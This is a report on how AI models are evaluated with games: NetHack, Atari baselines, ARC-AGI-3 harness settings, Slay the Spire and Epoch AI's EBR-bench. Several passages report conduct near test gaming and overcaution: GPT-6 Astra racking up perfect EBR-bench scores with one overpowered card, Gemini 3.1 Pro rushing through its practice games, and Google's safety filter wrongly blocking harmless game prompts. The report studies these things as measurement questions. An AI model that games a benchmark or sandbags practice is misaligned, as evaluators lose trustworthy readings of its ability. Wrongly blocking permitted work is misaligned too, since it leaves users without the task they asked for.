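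To see whether this distorts the ranking, the researchers replayed an older chess tournament in which every pair of 18 models had played all their matches. The scheduler always found the same top five using 24% of the matches, while spreading that number of matches evenly found them only 55% of the time. This is good evidence for chess, but the researchers haven't run the same check on real results from the other nine games. Ratings still depend on which models compete, but the scheduler reduces the number of matches needed to update them when that group changes.

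### Partial credit in NetHack

A test that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model passes. Partial credit can help, but the designer has to decide what counts as progress.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six game environments, from simple errands on a grid to *NetHack*, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Three score each task as either 0 or 100, and two give a percentage for partial achievements. At launch, GPT-4o averaged about 32% with text descriptions of the games and 23% when it also received images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 35% with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21%, partly because it scored zero on one text adventure after Google's safety filter wrongly flagged the prompts.

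*NetHack* needed a scoring system of its own. The game counts points, but winners can finish with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page describes the replacement:

1. The researchers took a large set of games played by people and noted the dungeon level and experience level that each player reached, and whether the player won.
2. For every level, they estimated the chance that a person who got that far went on to win.
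3. An agent receives the higher of its two values, one for dungeon level and one for experience. The starting position is worth 0% and a win 100%.

A score of 5% means that one in twenty people who reach the same level as the agent go on to win, not that the agent has completed a twentieth of the game. Those people usually gather strength and equipment on the way down. An agent that just runs down the stairs to that level also gets 5%, even if it arrives too weak to survive the next fight.

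OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at launch, averaged 1.57%. GPT-4o averaged 0.37% over five runs, with a standard error of 0.37. The mean and standard error are equal when only one of the five runs scores above zero, so GPT-4o's rank probably depends on a single game. Models often died from eating rotten food or ended the game by walking out of the dungeon, although they correctly described both dangers when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing.

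An agent's score also depends heavily on the controls it is given. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 32 games of *NetHack* with each of several interfaces. With basic actions, it averaged 1.78% at a cost of about $50 per game. With skills written in code, which bundle basic actions together and take over some of the routine work, it averaged 4.64% at about $6 per game.

On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) found no earlier recorded win by an agent based on a language model. Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, using a harness it had built itself. It kept its memory in files, wrote helper programs for tedious tasks and could consult the game's source code.

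This result comes from outside BALROG's leaderboard, which uses a much more limited setup. According to *PRO-LONG* (2026), the official agent receives only the last 16 observations and has no tools. A model that can win *NetHack* with files and helper programs may still score poorly there because it loses access to earlier observations. The leaderboard remains useful for comparing models under those conditions, but a low score no longer shows that a model can't win *NetHack*.

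Designers can also keep a game useful by raising its difficulty. For example, models have nearly mastered the easiest setting of *Slay the Spire* but still lose most games at the hardest, Chen reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026). Moving to a harder setting takes far less work than building an engine for another game. But it doesn't reduce contamination, since a model that has read a guide to the cards can use that guide at every setting.

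## Comparing models with people

A harder setting can separate two models' scores, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a person. That requires a *human baseline*, the scores of people who played the same game under stated conditions. Changing those conditions can affect the comparison as much as using a new model.

### Human-normalized scores

Games award points on very different scales, so researchers often convert an agent's points into a *human-normalized score*:

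(agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalized score puts an agent on a scale where 0% is the average score of a player that picks its moves at random and 100% is the human baseline. Suppose random play in the Ferry game earns 20 points, a person earns 60 and an agent earns 50. The agent's normalized score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75%. If the person practices and reaches 100 points, the agent's normalized score drops to (50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5%, although it still earns 50 points.

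The formula can produce very high scores when people barely beat random play. Suppose that in a second game, random play earns 20 points, the person 22 and the agent 30. The agent scores (30 − 20) / (22 − 20) = 500%. Averaging this with its 75% from the first game gives about 288%, which could be read as nearly three times human ability, even though the person is still better at the first game. When a benchmark has many games, the median is less sensitive to games like the second one.

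### The tester behind Atari's baseline

The usual human baseline for Atari games comes from the researchers who introduced DQN, a network that learned from the screen image. They based it on the scores of a games tester who had only brief practice at each game. In 2020 another group's agent beat this baseline at all 57 games in the standard set, and the group called the result superhuman, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021).

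Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had already shown how low that human baseline was. They applied the same formula to the human world records for 58 games. The median record scored 4,400%, which means it was 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score.

Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median score of 200%. When the researchers set 100% at the world record instead, the same published scores gave a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

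Records are a harsh standard, though. A record is the best of a huge number of attempts, while an agent's score is usually an average. Some records also took several hours of play, whereas researchers commonly stopped an agent's game after 30 minutes. In an easy game such as *Atlantis*, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long it may play. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions and let its games run past 30 minutes. Its median was 2.8%, compared with 2.6% when they ended games at 30 minutes, so the time limit explains very little of the gap between Rainbow and the records.

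The tester and the agent also had very different amounts of practice. Rainbow trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of nonstop play at the console's normal speed. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it also learns as efficiently as people do. That definition is stricter than most people would use for a chess program, but it is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure learning.

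### Choices that set the size of the gap

Atari's baseline involved decisions about players, practice and playing time. Similar decisions affect every comparison with people.

| Choice | People look stronger if | The model looks stronger if |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays | They hold the world record | They have never seen the game |
| Practice | They have played for years | They get one attempt, and the model has trained on the game |
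| Interface | They see a picture, and the model gets rows of numbers | The model gets a list of legal moves, and they have to work out what is legal |
| Which attempts count | Their best attempt counts against the model's average | The model's best attempt counts against their average |
| Tools | They may take notes, and the model may not | The model may run code, and they may not |

Existing benchmarks differ widely in their human baselines. The three students in LudoBench's baseline had watched tutorials and practiced, while SpeedrunBench compares models with record holders. EBR-bench's baseline comes from 15 people, so few that one unusually good player could move the average.

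Comparing one player's best score with another's average can make equal players look unequal. Suppose a person and a model each have an even chance of scoring 10 or 14 points in any game, so that both average 12. The person plays twice and reports the better score, which is 10 if both games score 10, a one in four chance, and 14 otherwise. The person's reported score therefore averages (3 × 14 + 10) / 4 = 13, one point above the model's average.

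With five attempts, the average best score rises to almost 13.9. A player who always scores 12 would gain nothing from extra attempts, so using the best score favors erratic players as well as persistent ones.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, compares models with people who are new to a game. It consists of small puzzle games made for the test. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The foundation describes the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

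1. For each level, the researchers rank the people who finished it by how many actions they took. The middle person's count is the baseline *h*. (With four finishers, they take the third.)
2. An agent that finishes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>. An agent that beats the baseline can earn a little extra, up to 115% according to the text, although the printed formula would allow 132%.
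3. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.
4. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The final score is the average over all the games.

In this invented game, the baseline is 20 actions on every level.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
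| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The agent finishes four of the five levels and scores 4.75 out of 15, or 32%. The squaring is meant to penalize trying everything until something works. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline, because it could then earn at most 4% for the level.

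The score counts only actions, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can therefore compute for as long as it likes between moves without losing credit. The human players had about 20 minutes per game. They received $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so it made sense to press a key to see what happened. Some could probably have used fewer actions if asked. OpenAI notes that the models aren't told how they are scored either.

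### What "100% human" means

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that some people solved each game, which doesn't show that a typical person could solve them all.

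The baseline on a hard level is also better than a typical player's result, because it leaves out everyone who failed. If four of ten people finish a level, the baseline is the third-best result out of ten.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rules make a low average likely. People who fail a level score zero on it, and someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses 75 points, far more than a fast player can gain.

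A model can therefore score well below 100% and still outperform the average tester. The official rankings use 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the web and describes as harder for both people and AI. The average person would probably score below 48% on them.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter.

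The difference is what the model keeps from one move to the next. OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and, instead of dropping old material, used *compaction*, which replaces a long record with a summary so the model can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

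ARC Prize's provider adapter keeps the reasoning and uses compaction in the same way. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model select which notes to carry forward. Astra's results also depended on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much private reasoning it does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
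| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The headline score for the standard harness comes from a run at maximum reasoning effort, while the one for the adapter comes from a run at high effort. At equal effort, the gap is between 36 and 81 points. Reasoning effort had little effect on the score with the adapter, but with the standard harness the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness can keep.

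OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score in its main text and calls the benchmark saturated. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that press coverage compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, so the headline of Constantin's article overstates the harness's role. The harness accounts for much of the 99.9%, but Sol didn't come close to that score with similar settings on easier games.

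The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar mismatch in its comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score is from the public games, but Opus 5's seems to be from the harder semi-private games, since it was about four times the previous record of 7.8%.

### Scores from March to December

Models barely improved on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, slightly less than the best model at the benchmark's launch. Models improved quickly after that. The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

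| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness. These results don't show which would lead if both had an adapter, and testing that could hardly separate them because adapter scores are now so close to the maximum.

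### Which harness is fairer

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so that no company gains from software it built around its own model. The foundation had good reason to worry about this. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. A score like 97.1% may mostly reflect what the harness's programmers knew about the games.

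In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a special harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. The harness reached 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score was below 8%. But if a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another model and kept the higher score, so the 99% is partly a best-of-two result.

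The argument for the adapter is that it isn't a special harness of this kind. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. According to The Decoder, Chollet concedes that there is "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

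The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. The testers in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move, and nobody would accept a human baseline from people who forgot their plan after every key press. A model doesn't need a perfect memory for the comparison to be fair, but it should at least have access to its own recent thoughts.

The answer is less clear when comparing models from different companies. An identical interface doesn't suit all models equally if some depend more than others on private reasoning. But each adapter is different, and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

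People see a colored picture, but models receive it as text with either harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits models on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. The foundation denies that perception is the obstacle, pointing out that Opus 4.6 solved the Duke version of a game from the same text. But the Duke harness let the model process its record of the game with Python code, which may have helped it perceive the picture.

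### When the model has a calculator

Tools can change what a game tests, even if the rules and the model stay the same. *Balatro* is a poker-based computer game in which players collect joker cards that change how hands score. *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reported that a bot by Jacopo Attolini had repeatedly won at what many players consider the hardest combination of settings. The bot used Python for its calculations.

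Arithmetic is a large part of *Balatro*. A hand scores its chips times a multiplier, and jokers take effect from left to right. Suppose a hand has 60 chips and a multiplier of 8, one joker adds 10 to the multiplier, and another doubles it. If the adding joker comes first, the hand scores 60 × (8 + 10) × 2 = 2,160. In the other order, it scores 60 × (8 × 2 + 10) = 1,560. Five jokers can be arranged in 120 orders, and a short program can check them all instantly, while a person usually has to estimate which is best.

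A bot with Python can calculate scores in code, so the game mainly tests which cards it buys and which risks it takes. This is a good test if the designer wants to measure planning, but the people in the baseline should then have a score calculator too. Attolini also withdrew a claim that the bot wins "reliably". The bot's wins show that it can beat the setting, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many games it lost.

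ARC Prize had the same problem when it let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote three programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked their predictions against the game. ARC Prize's human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so it treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

### SpireClimb

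ARC-AGI-3 compares models with newcomers. Comparing them with experts requires a game setting that experts don't always beat. In *Slay the Spire*, a player climbs a tower, fighting with a growing deck of cards, and one defeat ends the run. The game has 20 levels above the basic difficulty, and each adds a handicap to the earlier ones. Epoch AI's SpireClimb, released in October 2026, uses these difficulty levels as a scale.

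A difficulty scale is useful because two players are easiest to tell apart when neither wins or loses almost every game. Suppose one player's odds of winning are four times the other's at every setting. At an easy setting, they might win 98% and 92% of their games, and at a very hard one, 2% and 0.5%. At a setting in between, they would win 67% and 33%, and a few dozen games would usually be enough to tell them apart.

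Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the highest and lowest results, along with estimates for top human players. They also cover *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, basic difficulty | 98% | – | – |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 20% | About 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | – | About 95% |

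The other models won almost none of their games at the hardest setting of the original. The difference between Astra and Sol at that setting is too small to rank them unless each played far more than 100 games.

The sequel serves as a check on contamination, because the original is nearly ten years old and the web is full of advice about it. Astra won more often at the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, as the human estimates also show. The result of correcting for this difference depends on the method. Astra won a fifth as often as top players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel, so the gap was smaller in the sequel by that measure. The gap was larger when measured by odds, since top players' odds of winning were about 28 times Astra's in the original and 35 times in the sequel. Prior knowledge can't be the whole reason for Astra's wins, but these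 figures don't show how much it helped.

Software can do better than the gap with experts suggests. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that won 90 of 100 games at the original game's hardest setting with one of its characters. The program had played 13.8 million practice games, which would take a person more than 1,500 years at one game per hour, and it examined up to 262,000 positions per move. In the sequel, a specialized program called AlphaDefect wins about 80% of its games at the Ascension 10 difficulty, according to *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* (Kaneko, 2026).

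Amber Eye also sends its moves directly to the game, while the models in SpireClimb must click the right things on the screen. The models may have lost some games they would have won with an easier interface.

### Which gaps have closed

General-purpose models caught up with newcomers and average players at several games in September 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on ARC-AGI-3's public games, even with the better settings. In September, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its score of 62.7% with the standard harness was probably also above the average tester's. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI has found that models starting with GPT-6 Astra score above the median person on average and occasionally match the benchmark's best players.

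The gap between models and experts was still wide in October. At *Slay the Spire*'s hardest setting, top players won more than four times as many games as the best model. The best human-written *StarCraft* bots were also far ahead in McPheeters' benchmark, though the models had a one-hour limit and the people who wrote those bots did not.

People are also still cheaper per game. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for a win.

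## Earthborne Rangers: one benchmark from design to revision

Epoch AI launched EBR-bench on July 1, 2026 and reported that AI models didn't get better at a board game with practice. Over the next twelve weeks, the researchers changed how they scored the models, how much text the models could keep in view, and which cards the models could play. They also paid people to play the same game and had an outside organization audit the benchmark. By October, newer models were improving with practice.

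### Why this game

The researchers wanted to know whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task by doing it repeatedly, as a new employee does. Such a model would be more useful but harder to test for safety, because it could acquire a dangerous skill after release.

The benchmark needed a game that models played badly at first but could plausibly get better at. Models were already good at many one-off puzzle games, and in a game full of pictures, a low score might come from poor vision rather than poor learning. *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure game played almost entirely through text, avoids both problems and requires long-term planning as well as good decisions each turn.

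A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, but the benchmark uses only the first five, which introduce the game. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs, so there is plenty of room to improve.

### The deck as health, time and resources

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Hostile creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck and so shortens the day.

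In a simplified example, a player has 12 cards left in the deck and draws one each round. A nearby creature causes two fatigue per round.

1. If the player ignores the creature, the deck shrinks by three cards per round and lasts four rounds.
2. If the player spends the first round dealing with the creature, that round still costs three cards. The other nine then last nine rounds.

A player who starts immediately on an objective that takes six rounds of work therefore cannot finish it, but one who deals with the creature first can.

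Epoch AI measured how much fatigue players took and how many rounds per day this gave them. The last column shows the number of rounds per day multiplied by five.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

The figures fit a simple formula. If *f* is the fatigue per round, a day lasts 24 / (1 + *f*) rounds, as if the player used up one card per round in normal play and lost *f* more to fatigue. By this formula, cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.5 adds only 1.5 rounds to a day, while cutting it from 1.6 to 0.6 adds almost six, so the same reduction helps a player more if they are already careful.

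### What the agent knows and what counts

An agent's prompt contains the compressed rulebook and explains the experiment, the scoring and the tools. The agent can look up cards and view a map, and a text-based route finder helps models that are poor at reading images.

The guide to the differences between the printed and digital games serves as a documented ruling, because an agent that expects the printed rule can find out in advance that the engine works differently. But the guide, like the full rulebook and the glossary, is in a separate file that the agent has to open. If the agent relies on the compressed rulebook and misunderstands a rule, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was the misunderstanding or bad tactics.

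The 21 objectives are missions to complete, rewards to unlock and notable events to trigger. The agent has to discover what they are. In the current version, it plays ten times, eight for practice and two that count. Its *topline score* is the higher of those two scores.

An agent can't keep the full record of ten long games in its context, so compaction replaces the record with a summary several times per playthrough. A folder of notes is the agent's only dependable way to keep specific details, so learning from practice depends heavily on what it writes down.

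### The launch results

At launch, agents played the game 10 or 30 times, and their score was the average over the last fifth of their playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start.

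Fatigue was the main tactical problem. The models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the threats around them, and they left resources unused. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low fatigue figures in playthroughs 21 to 24 were misleading. These were its last chances to practice, but it ended each day as fast as it could, by means that caused no fatigue, to get to the playthroughs that counted.

The models also tried few decks. Players choose one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one model never tried a second type. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

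Eight practice playthroughs are too few to try all 32 types, and a player who keeps changing decks has less time to learn any of them. Sticking with one deck can therefore be sensible once the player has compared a few, but it's a poor choice when the player has no idea whether the deck is any good.

To test whether better notes would solve the problem, the researchers gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. The researchers considered this modest, since the guide was close to an answer key. The result suggests the models had trouble following good advice as well as working it out for themselves.

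But the guide may also have been part of the problem. The researchers later replaced it with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to take in the game, and the new guide had a larger effect. Following a list of steps is easier than applying general advice, so the larger gain doesn't show that models could have learned the same things from practice.

The evidence at launch had other limits. Each model had only one to three runs, each a full series of playthroughs, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The human comparison relied on one experienced player looking back on past games. The researchers warned that they might not have found the best way to get the models to play well. They had briefly tried letting models run code and using the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, but saw no significant improvement.

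Epoch AI took the results as evidence that models were still fairly limited to the kinds of tasks in their training data. In its July newsletter, it described the benchmark as a tool for detecting if and when models start to learn from experience.

### Best of two, and the size of the memory

The second version of EBR-bench, released on July 27, replaced the average of the final playthroughs with the better of the last two, to match the rules the researchers were using for human players. Taking the better score raises the result of any player whose scores vary, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The new version also required at least ten runs per model, which made the results much more reliable.

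The same update introduced a direct measure of learning. The researchers run the model in two ways:

1. In the normal run, the model has all its practice playthroughs before the two that count.
2. In a separate run, the model plays only twice and has instructions to score as high as possible immediately.
3. The *learning score* is the first topline score minus the second.

A model that reaches 9 objectives after practice and 6 without it has a learning score of 3. Comparing these two results works better than comparing the start and end of a single run, because a model may not play its practice games for score. Gemini's rushed playthroughs, for example, would have been a poor baseline.

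The update also changed when compaction starts, from 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 90% of the most a model can take in. The researchers expected they would need to experiment with this setting, and by August 11 they had results for five models. The table shows how much each model's score changed when compaction started at 250,000 tokens instead of the higher limit.

| Model | Change in score | Approximate change in objectives |
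|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

More memory lowered GPT-5.5's score and raised Fable 5's. The gap between them changes by 25.2 points, or more than five objectives, depending on which memory setting both use. That change is larger than the gain from the original strategy guide. A researcher who tested only one setting could easily have attributed the gap to a difference in skill.

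In the third version of the benchmark, Epoch AI ran every model at both settings and reported the better result. This is fair to models with different needs, but it doubles the number of runs and gives each model two chances at a lucky average. Since September 22, all models have used the lower setting except the Claude Fable series, the only models that clearly benefited from the higher one. The change saves money, but if a new model from another company also needed a large memory, its score would be too low and nobody would notice.

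### Fifteen recruits

Between July 15 and August 15, the researchers replaced their single expert with a human baseline of 15 people recruited from their personal and professional networks. The participants had varying experience with games and with *Earthborne Rangers* itself. The researchers paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A topline score of 10 or more, which the researchers labeled "better than AI", earned a 25% bonus, and a score of 15 or more raised it to 50%.

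People played under conditions similar to the agents'. They used a private text website that ran the same engine, with boxes and colors to make the cards easier to read. They had the same information about the game, and they had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. The researchers strongly discouraged them from looking for help online, where there is little useful advice on this version anyway.

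Ten playthroughs can take 40 hours or more, so participants could stop early. They had to announce in advance that their next two playthroughs would count, which prevented them from waiting for a lucky game and then stopping.

The published results exclude two people who dropped out early. If they left because they were doing badly, the average could be too high. For example, if the other 13 averaged 12 objectives and these two would have averaged 4, the average for all 15 would have been 10.9. Epoch AI's charts now show only the average and the top result, from a player who completed all 21 objectives.

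People's learning scores are less reliable than the models'. A person can't forget the game and start again without practice, so the researchers compared each participant's final two playthroughs with the first two. This could exaggerate learning if people didn't take the early playthroughs seriously. The researchers read the records of play and found no one who did this, but the human and model scores still measure slightly different things.

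### The audit

Epoch AI also hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine EBR-bench. The auditors reviewed the first version on July 31, a few days after the second had come out. They gave no overall verdict because their review format wasn't yet standardized. In October they audited another Epoch AI benchmark, a set of chess puzzles, and gave it their "Verified" rating.

The auditors called EBR-bench "extremely well constructed" as a test of game playing and found no particular flaws in its tasks. They also found a bug in the engine, which the researchers fixed on August 27, after the human baseline had ended on August 15. In its response to the audit, Epoch AI doesn't describe the bug or its effect on scores.

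The auditors were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. They agreed that it may measure learning but thought the setup held the models back. A model could plausibly learn between playthroughs only through its notes and compaction summaries, and the notes were often bad. Agents left contradictions in them and filled them with irrelevant stories instead of long-term strategy.

| Suggestion | Response | Reason |
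|---|---|---|
| Test models without notes or compaction | Partly accepted: the two-playthrough runs greatly reduce both | Models compact several times per playthrough, so turning everything off would be impractical |
| Make agents reorganize their notes regularly | Declined | Keeping good notes is part of the ability under test |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped | The extra games cost a lot and had little effect |
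| Warn agents before compaction, and time it to fit breaks in the game | Declined | Coping with compaction is part of the ability under test |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, although the researchers found the idea compelling | In practice, people would use each company's own method |

The main disagreement is about what the score should represent. The researchers want to measure how well a model learns with little help, as it would for an ordinary user. The auditors asked how well a model could learn with a better setup. Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure that upper limit.

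The researchers' choice is reasonable for predicting how a model will do in an ordinary job, but it fits less well with the safety concern they raised at launch. A safety tester needs to know whether a model can learn something dangerous once its user adds a regular review of its notes, and adding such a review isn't difficult.

If each company's models use that company's compaction method, as the last suggestion in the table has it, a higher score may come from a better summary rather than a better model. The leaderboard therefore compares models together with their compaction methods.

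### The banned card

GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than any earlier model. According to Epoch AI's summary of its *EBR-bench update* of October 7, 2026, the model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player skip much of the work of managing fatigue and traveling efficiently. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had discovered how much it could do.

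Epoch AI banned the card on September 22, with the fourth version of the benchmark. The researchers removed it from the game and all the reference material, so agents no longer see any reference to it. They acknowledged that using it was legitimate and that the best player in the human baseline had also used it. They banned it because they wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

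This is a good reason if the trick makes the rest of the game unnecessary. A model that finds the trick can get a perfect score without learning to handle creatures, plan routes or save cards, so the score would hide any weakness in these skills. The trick would also have left the benchmark close to saturation, since Astra already got the maximum score more than half the time.

Yet recognizing a powerful card is part of learning a card game. If Astra discovered through practice what the card could do, noted it and used it in the scored games, it did what the benchmark was meant to detect. If it saw this as soon as it read the card, the high scores are evidence of good planning but not of learning. The two-playthrough runs could help show which happened. With the card allowed, a model that needs practice to discover the trick should do much worse in those runs than after eight practice games.

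The timing is also awkward, because the researchers changed the rules after one model had done extremely well, and the change mainly affected that model. To check whether older scores were still usable, they tested several other leading or near-leading models with the card banned and found no significant effect on topline scores. They replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with scores from runs without the card. The scores for all other models released before Astra still come from games in which the card was available.

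The check is reassuring, but it can't rule out a small effect. Suppose a model's topline score has a standard deviation of three objectives between runs. With five runs under each condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 objectives, so a real loss of two objectives could easily be mistaken for noise. A better reason to leave the older scores alone is that those models never learned to use the card well, so any loss would have been small.

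The ban affects comparisons with people more. Testing for the human baseline ended more than a month before the ban, so participants could use the card, and the top player, who completed 21 objectives, did. A new model on the leaderboard has to match that score without the card, in a different and probably harder game. The average human score may be nearly unaffected if few participants understood the card.

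As a partial solution, the researchers plan to test each new model both with and without the card, much as speedrunners keep separate records for runs with and without glitches. The runs with the card are the right ones to compare with the human baseline, but the public charts include only the runs without it. The researchers plan to publish articles about the runs with the card when the results are notable.

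The ban also affects the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index combines results from 59 benchmarks, including EBR-bench, into a single measure of a model's ability. With so many benchmarks, EBR-bench should have little influence on most models' ratings, but the index, like the leaderboard, now uses scores from games played with slightly different cards.

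### Models that learn

The same September update added a second harness, in which a head agent can send up to four other agents to play at the same time. The researchers had seen models try the same strategies repeatedly, as they had with the decks at launch, and wanted to know whether a team would explore more. The head agent can delegate games or play them itself, but no agent can start the two scored playthroughs until all the practice games are over. The leaderboard still uses a single agent.

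In July, the researchers set the bar for "better than AI" at 10 of 21 objectives. Leading models now beat the median person on average, according to Epoch AI. They also occasionally match the best players, possibly because of the card, which Astra used to reach its perfect scores. Astra's leaderboard score, however, comes from games without the card.

Learning scores have also changed. At the time of the audit, they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means a model did worse after practice than without it, which the researchers attribute to poor notes. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed between two and three more. The researchers also observed that more capable models wrote better notes.

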